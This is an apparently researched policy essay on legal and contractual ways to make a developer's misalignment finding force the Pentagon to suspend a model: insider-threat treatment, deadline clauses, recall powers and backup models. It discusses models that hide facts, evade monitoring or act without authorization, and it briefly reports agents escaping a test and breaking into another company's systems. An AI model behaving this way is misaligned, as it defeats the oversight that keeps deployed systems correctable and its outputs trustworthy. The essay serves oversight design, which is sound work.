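Hegseth's AI strategy of January 9, 2026 did not expressly repeal the 2020 principles or Directive 3000.09, and OpenAI's contract the next month still cited the 2023 version of the directive. But the strategy told officials how to weigh a warning, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An authorizing official who left a suspect model running could quote that sentence in their defense.

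President Trump's June 5 memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), is more useful to an official who wants to stop the model. It requires the national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Steerability means the ability to shape a model's internal behavior so that it pursues the objectives people give it, so a misaligned model fails that requirement almost by definition. Controllability means the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed".

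An official could therefore cite the president's policy as a reason to remove a misaligned model. But the memorandum has the same weakness as the 2020 principles, because it requires the ability to take corrective action and leaves officials to decide when action is needed.

The memorandum also defines "AI incident response" to include responses to unintentional drops in performance and technical malfunctions. But the published text uses the term only in its list of definitions and attaches no duties to it. The memorandum called for a classified annex within 90 days, which may assign such duties.

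Developers have less freedom to act on their own. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or materially change a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes this as a requirement for "prior approval". The requirement doesn't stop a developer from giving a warning, but someone in government has to agree before the warning has any effect on the model.

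Another clause of the memorandum might discourage warnings. It tells the defense secretary and other agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. A developer's lawyers could worry that the government would treat repeated honest fault reports as proof that the company can't supply steerable AI. That would be a strange reading, since the reports help the government control its systems, but after Anthropic's experience a cautious lawyer would probably raise the concern.

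Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09. In late July, Tan still described the update as forthcoming, and there is no reliable public report that the Pentagon has issued it since. The 2023 version is therefore probably still in force. The 2020 principles probably are too, though the memorandum tells agencies to revise any guidance that conflicts with it.

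The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* rescinded National Security Directive 42 and National Security Memorandum 8, the legal basis for the NSA director's authority over other agencies' classified systems. The director is still the National Manager for those systems, but would now have to use the new memorandum as the basis for an order to remove a model from all of them.

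### Whether civilian rules on stopping risky AI apply

Civilian agencies have a clearer duty to act. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires them to test and monitor "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. If a high-impact use doesn't meet the minimum standards, the agency must stop using the AI for that purpose.

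The memorandum exempts national security systems, so the duty could apply to a model on the Pentagon's unclassified GenAI.mil platform but not to the same model on the classified SIPRNet. The exemption protects secrets and gives commanders flexibility, but it removes the duty from the systems where outsiders are least able to notice a problem.

President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 came with a separate framework for national security systems, which banned some uses of AI and set out steps for managing the risks of others. Trump's June memorandum rescinded both. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* argues that the replacement gives agencies little guidance on how to protect people's rights. EPIC, a privacy group, was mainly worried about surveillance, but losing the detailed framework also leaves officials with fewer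 written steps to follow when a model is faulty.

A replacement may come from the June memorandum, which required the Committee on National Security Systems and the budget office to write a policy on AI in national security systems by early September. The policy should follow civilian rules such as M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". If it copies the duty to stop using AI that doesn't meet the rules' requirements, the authorizing official would be required, as well as allowed, to stop using such AI. It is unclear whether the committee has finished the policy or will publish it.

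### Whether anyone could enforce these duties in court

Probably nobody could get a court to order the Pentagon to follow these policies. The June memorandum ends with the usual statement that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government. The 2020 principles and Directive 3000.09 are internal rules, and courts seldom let outsiders sue over those.

The Administrative Procedure Act lets people sue an agency that fails to act, but the Supreme Court held in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) that they can sue only over a specific step the law requires the agency to take. A general instruction to keep AI controllable is too vague to support such a suit. The act also doesn't cover "military authority exercised in the field in time of war", which could rule out a suit over a model that supports combat operations.

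The developer would struggle even to get a court to hear its case. It would have to show a concrete injury of its own, but the people most at risk from false intelligence are soldiers and civilians abroad. It could argue that a failure would damage its reputation, but outsiders normally wouldn't know that the model had failed, or even that the military was using it.

Whistleblowers have a better chance in court. A researcher fired for making a protected report could win back their job and lost pay, but the model could keep running.

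The rules that set a firm deadline, such as one hour for the cloud operator or 15 days in California, require someone to pass on the warning but don't require anyone to stop the model.

### Treating the model as an insider threat

Pistillo and colleagues want the government to treat a misaligned model much as it treats an employee with a security clearance who might do harm. Most of them work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and one works at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Both organizations would benefit if agencies did more of this testing, but the argument doesn't depend on these affiliations.

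Federal policy defines an insider threat as the danger that someone with authorized access will use it, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. A model on a classified network has authorized access to secret documents. If it's misaligned, it could leak them, sabotage work or hide what it has done. The definition doesn't require malice, so applying it to a model doesn't depend on whether the model can have intentions.

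An insider threat office might reasonably conclude that an AI model isn't its responsibility, because most of the existing rules define an insider as a person or as personnel. But a model could also have legitimate access and be good at avoiding detection. The paper's human examples of insider threats include Terry Childs, a network engineer who locked San Francisco out of parts of its own computer network, and Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official who passed secrets to a foreign state and concealed it for many years.

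The change would bring useful powers. Agencies already monitor what people do on classified networks, and their insider threat offices can open an inquiry on suspicion. When credible information raises doubts about an employee, a commander can suspend that person's access immediately and investigate afterward. A model, by contrast, keeps running while officials decide whether the evidence is good enough.

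A security clearance also follows a person from job to job. If the Army suspended an analyst for inventing intelligence, the Navy would find the suspension when it checked the analyst's record. Models have no such record, so the Navy in the earlier example could keep using a model that the Army had shut off. A shared record for each model would let one suspension alert every authorizing official who relied on that model.

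Pistillo and colleagues also recommend testing each model in the setting where it will be used, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that limit the damage if the monitoring fails. They want the government to decide in advance which behaviors disqualify a model, and to have procedures for containing it, revoking its access and reviewing the case. Each morning, a monitor could compare a sample of the nightly summaries with the original messages. This could help the Army catch the missing facts without anyone reading everything.

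The paper goes too far when it calls the risk from a model "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from a person. Suspending a model could take a tool away from thousands of people in the middle of an operation, while suspending an analyst removes one person from a unit. Investigators also know how to look for debts, foreign contacts and grudges, and a model has none of these. They could interview the model, but if it deceives its overseers, its answers would be poor evidence.

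These problems are a reason to cut a suspect model's access in steps. Just as a unit can move an employee under investigation to less sensitive work, it could stop a model from writing to databases while still letting analysts question it in a chat window. Some of this needs no new policy, because security staff could suspend the nightly job's credentials on suspicion, as they would with any other account.

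## How could a safety finding be given binding force?

The most practical way to make a developer's safety finding binding is to give an official a deadline to decide whether the model should keep running, and to suspend the model if the official misses it. At present, a suspect model keeps running while officials deliberate. A deadline would limit that time without giving the developer the power to shut the model off on its own, because the official could still sign a decision to keep it running.

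No public rule or contract yet gives a safety finding binding force. Three arrangements could force a stop or a decision, and a fourth would reduce the downsides of stopping.

| Arrangement | Legal form | Who decides | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline clause | Pentagon contract, repeated in the authorization | Authorizing official | Staff suspend the model |
| Expiring safety statement | Condition of the authorization | Authorizing official | Permission to use the model lapses |
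| Recall power | Act of Congress | A government body, such as the NSA director | The model keeps running |
| Standing replacement | Purchasing requirement and a second approved model | Program manager | The suspect model keeps running |

### The bills before Congress

Congress is closer to requiring warnings than to requiring anyone to act on them. In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. The bill would give the defense secretary 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

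Those companies would have to disclose their security practices, who can access their model weights, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without a prompt. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that this information was still accurate and complete. They would also have to report national security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours, and worrying model behavior within seven days of discovering that it was material.

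This fits a misaligned model better than the existing reporting rules do. But the reported provisions don't require anyone to suspend the model, and the Army's nightly job could run seven times before the report was due. The rules also might not cover some developers. Anthropic's 2025 agreement had a $200 million ceiling but less than $2 million in initial funding, and it is unclear which figure would determine whether the rules apply.

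No vote on the bill has been publicly reported, but its provisions may have a better chance inside the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the versions that the full House and the Senate committee had passed by mid-October. The Senate Armed Services Committee says its version would create a central repository for incident reports. Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* describes Banks's work on insider-threat reporting as part of the defense bill. A milder House proposal from June, Representative Ronny Jackson's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026), would give AI contractors only voluntary security guidance.

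Gillibrand had already introduced a broader bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which went to the Armed Services Committee in June. It would add a clause to Pentagon contracts for frontier models requiring companies to report "deceptive behavior" and "unauthorized autonomous action," among other things. The secretary would forward each report to a list of recipients that includes the contracting officer, the chief information officer and the NSA's AI Security Center, but not authorizing officials.

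For high-consequence uses, such as intelligence support for lethal targeting, Gillibrand's bill also requires an accountable person with the "authority and practical ability" to pause or terminate the system, but it leaves other laws, policies and circumstances to determine when that person must do so.

### How the military grounds an aircraft

The military already has a way to take equipment out of service based on a manufacturer's evidence. In April 2022, maintainers at Hill Air Force Base in Utah found a faulty explosive cartridge in an F-35's ejection seat. Martin-Baker, the seat's maker, traced the fault to a gap in its production process. In July, the Air Force grounded nearly 300 training aircraft and suspended F-35 flights while crews checked the cartridges.

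For the Army's Chinooks, the manufacturer supplied the evidence and the military decided which aircraft could fly. A deadline clause would divide the work the same way. Aviation also has the right default, since a crew that doubts an aircraft is safe keeps it grounded until someone clears it.

A model can't be inspected the way the aircraft were. Crews could check each cartridge, replace the bad ones and return the aircraft to service. Every copy of a model version has the same weights, so inspection can't separate good copies from bad ones, and no test can show with similar confidence that a model has the right aims. The military also knows where each of its aircraft is, but there is no public sign that it keeps a similar register of which systems use which model. The Pentagon could create one fairly cheaply, and without it a recall could easily miss some copies, such as the Navy's.

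Even though people could inspect the parts, about three months passed between the first faulty cartridge and the stand-down. A clause for AI models therefore needs explicit deadlines.

### A contract clause with a deadline

The clause would go into the Pentagon's contract with the developer, or with the integrator if the developer has no direct contract. A workable version might have these terms:

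- A safety finding is a signed statement that the developer's tests have revealed a listed fault in a particular version of the model. The listed faults are falsifying or hiding information, evading monitoring, and acting without authorization. The developer must attach the tests so that others can repeat them.
- Within four hours of receiving the finding, the program manager pauses automatic jobs that use that version and warns its users.
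- Within 24 hours, the authorizing official either suspends the model or signs a decision to continue, with reasons and conditions. If the official does neither, the program manager suspends it.
- Within 72 hours, the NSA's AI Security Center reports whether it has reproduced the fault.
- A decision to continue expires after seven days, and only the chief information officer of that military service can renew it.

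Suspending the model here means blocking every user and automatic job. The operator keeps the weights for investigators.

A contract alone would be too weak, because the usual remedy for breaking it is money. The authorizing official should therefore copy the deadlines into the system's authorization. If the unit then missed a deadline and kept using the model, it would violate the authorization, which the program manager has to enforce.

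Suppose the developer finds that its model leaves out messages that contradict the model's earlier mistakes. Suppose also that the Army has a register of its models and an approved replacement.

| Time | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday, 2 a.m. (hour 0) | Developer's head of safety testing | Sends the finding and the tests to the Army program's duty officer and the NSA center |
| 3 a.m. (hour 1) | Duty officer | Calls the developer back on a known number and confirms that the Army runs this version |
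| 5 a.m. (hour 3) | Program manager | Pauses the nightly job and marks its summaries as unreliable, an hour before analysts read them |
| 9 a.m. (hour 7) | Pentagon chief information officer's staff | Find the Navy's application in the register and alert its authorizing official |
| 8 p.m. (hour 18) | Army authorizing official | Lets analysts keep using the chat window for an urgent operation if they check every answer against the original messages |
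| Monday, 8 p.m. (hour 66) | NSA center | Reports that it has reproduced the fault |
| Tuesday, 9 a.m. (hour 79) | Army authorizing official | Suspends the model and moves the work to the replacement |

If the NSA had found nothing, the official could have restarted the nightly job on Tuesday, and the Army would have lost about three nights of automatic summaries.

In a real case, 72 hours might be too short to reproduce a subtle fault. The official would then have to decide using only the developer's evidence. If the Army had fine-tuned its copy, the NSA would also need to run the tests on that copy, inside the classified network.

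The clause lets the authorizing official sign a decision to continue within minutes, and an urgent operation would be a good reason to sign one. This addresses a fair objection commanders could raise, that a company's email should not interrupt an operation.

The clause must also comply with the June memorandum, which bars companies from being able to "prevent use of" an AI system, as quoted in LexBlog's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). A developer could use the clause to force a decision, but an official could always overrule the developer, so the developer could not prevent use. The government would also have approved this procedure by signing the contract. A hostile defense secretary might still call the clause a supply chain risk.

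### False alarms and ignored warnings

Stop buttons can be underused or misused. Perez recounts how, in February 2026, people at a station near Boston spent more than 20 minutes walking past a man caught in an escalator without pressing its stop button. The man later died. Anyone can also press that button for no reason, and the sudden stop can injure riders.

A developer might trigger a shutdown for political reasons. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports Emil Michael's argument that one private company should not control the military's rules and policies. The clause reduces this risk by covering only listed faults in the model's behavior, not objections to how the military uses it. The contract could also require the developer to say whether it had suspended the same version for other customers. Officials would have good reason to be suspicious if the developer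 was still selling that version to banks. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is also a crime under 18 U.S.C. § 1001.

The developer might also be tempted to keep quiet, since it could lose business over a finding. To reduce that temptation, the Pentagon could keep paying the company during the first week of a suspension and promise not to treat honest findings as grounds for ending its contracts under the June memorandum.

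The clause is weaker against an agency that ignores a true warning. An official could sign a decision to continue, and the chief information officer could renew it every week. They could use Hegseth's speed-first AI strategy as an excuse. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) contrasts that strategy with a law that requires the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of delay against security risks when it sets AI security rules for contractors.

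The contract could require officials who decide to keep using the model despite a safety finding to send a signed explanation to the inspector general and the congressional armed services committees. This wouldn't stop the model, but after a failure, investigators could see who made the decision and why.

### A safety statement that expires

The deadline clause works only if the developer sends a finding. An authorizing official could instead require a new safety statement from the developer every 90 days as a condition of using the model. The developer would list the tests it had run on that version since its last statement and confirm that it knew of no listed fault. If no statement arrived, permission to use the model would lapse, but the rest of the application would keep running.

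The official could probably do this without a new law, because authorizations already carry conditions and end dates. Under Senator Gillibrand's June bill, authorizations for certain autonomous weapons would similarly expire after three years. When requesting a renewal, the defense secretary would have to certify that the weapon had stayed within its approved limits.

If the developer had to sign, it could switch off the model just by refusing. This requirement would look much more like a veto than the deadline clause does, and would probably conflict with the June memorandum. It would also have failed badly in 2026, when troops were still using Claude while Anthropic and the Pentagon were in court.

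If the developer won't provide a statement, the official could accept one from the NSA's AI Security Center or sign a 30-day extension. The missing statement would then force a review without giving the developer control. Developers' lawyers would still try to make the statements as vague as possible, so the authorization should specify the tests.

### A recall power in law

Congress could give one government body the power to recall a model version from every national security system. No federal law gives any body that power today. The body would examine the safety finding, order agencies to suspend the version, and decide when they could use it again.

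Perez argues that the phrase "kill switch" makes the problem sound too technical, because lawmakers also have to settle who may stop a system, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. Perez used two language models to classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213. In roughly 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. Where someone could have stopped it, cases of informational harm, such as false summaries, mostly lacked legal authority or an institution to use it, while cases involving AI agents that act on their own mostly lacked the technical means. Incidents on classified networks may follow a different pattern.

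Perez's proposed reform has two layers. The first would require a working means of stopping an AI agent at every site where someone could halt it. It would also create emergency authority over the infrastructure and give supervisors and independent evaluators enforceable access to evidence. On a classified network, a recall body with these powers could order the cloud operator to stop a model for all users, and cleared evaluators could read conversations that the developer can't see. The second layer would add safeguards in case the agent can't be stopped, including fallbacks that don't depend on AI.

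Perez also found that only seven of forty AI governance instruments contain binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully specifies what to preserve or when operation may resume. A recall law should cover both, and could allow a system to return in stages, as Fable 5 did.

The Pentagon's new model assessment team would be a poor choice to hold the recall power. The chief digital and AI officer, whose office also promotes the use of AI, leads the team. Basumallik and colleagues note that its assessments of major systems aren't due until January 2028, and that systems with fewer than 500 users a year don't count as major. A small intelligence unit could therefore be using a dangerous model that the team had never assessed. The NSA director would be a better choice because the director has a role across agencies and a staff of AI security specialists, although the NSA has its own interest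 in keeping useful models.

Commanders would object that a distant agency could take away a tool in the middle of a battle. Congress could let the defense secretary override a recall in writing for a named operation, for a few days at a time, and require notice to the armed services committees. This exception would weaken the recall, but a president would be unlikely to sign a law without something like it.

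Other bills show that Congress is interested in AI failures, though none is known to include this power. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) describes an effort to add rules for containing models after OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covers a November proposal for a board to review cyber and AI problems.

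### A replacement ready to take over

An official is much more likely to suspend a model if the mission can continue without it. The Pentagon could require every important application to have a backup model from another developer, already tested and approved. The program manager would switch to the backup if an official suspended the first model, and would practice the switch every few months.

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, also want replaceable models, but their aim is to keep suppliers from influencing military decisions, whereas Perez wants more people to be able to stop a dangerous system. They define decision sovereignty as the state's control over policy, the routing of tasks, model versions, constraints, audit records and final action. They treat a supplier's power to withdraw its model as a threat, even if the supplier means well.

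They offer a conceptual argument with no experiment to support it. The threat of withdrawal also applies better to an online service than to a copy on a classified network, which the developer can't take back. And a state could control all six things without knowing that its model was misaligned, because the developer might be the only one with the evidence. The deadline clause combines ideas from each paper by requiring the state to make a decision in response to the developer's evidence.

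Both papers support fallbacks, and Wei and Shu's design would make switching models easier. It converts every model's output into a common format before other software uses it, so the Army's database would receive the same kind of threat label from either model. Wei and Shu also want systems to be able to return to an earlier version or keep working in a reduced mode.

The Pentagon has some of what it would need to switch to another model. The June memorandum calls for the rapid adoption of models "from multiple vendors", according to the White House, and Vincent reports that eight companies agreed in May to deploy AI on classified networks. But a contract with a second developer is much less useful than a second model that engineers have already tested in the application.

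Engineers would have to set up and test each job twice, which is expensive. The second model might have the same fault if its developer used similar data and training methods. The Pentagon could limit the cost by starting with jobs that units can't do without. It could also keep a fallback that uses no AI, such as a keyword filter and extra analysts.

Switching models also leaves the Pentagon dependent on the integrator. Toh and Mullins point out that Palantir owns the Maven platform, though taxpayers funded its development. The Pentagon should therefore require quick model switching in Palantir's contract as well.
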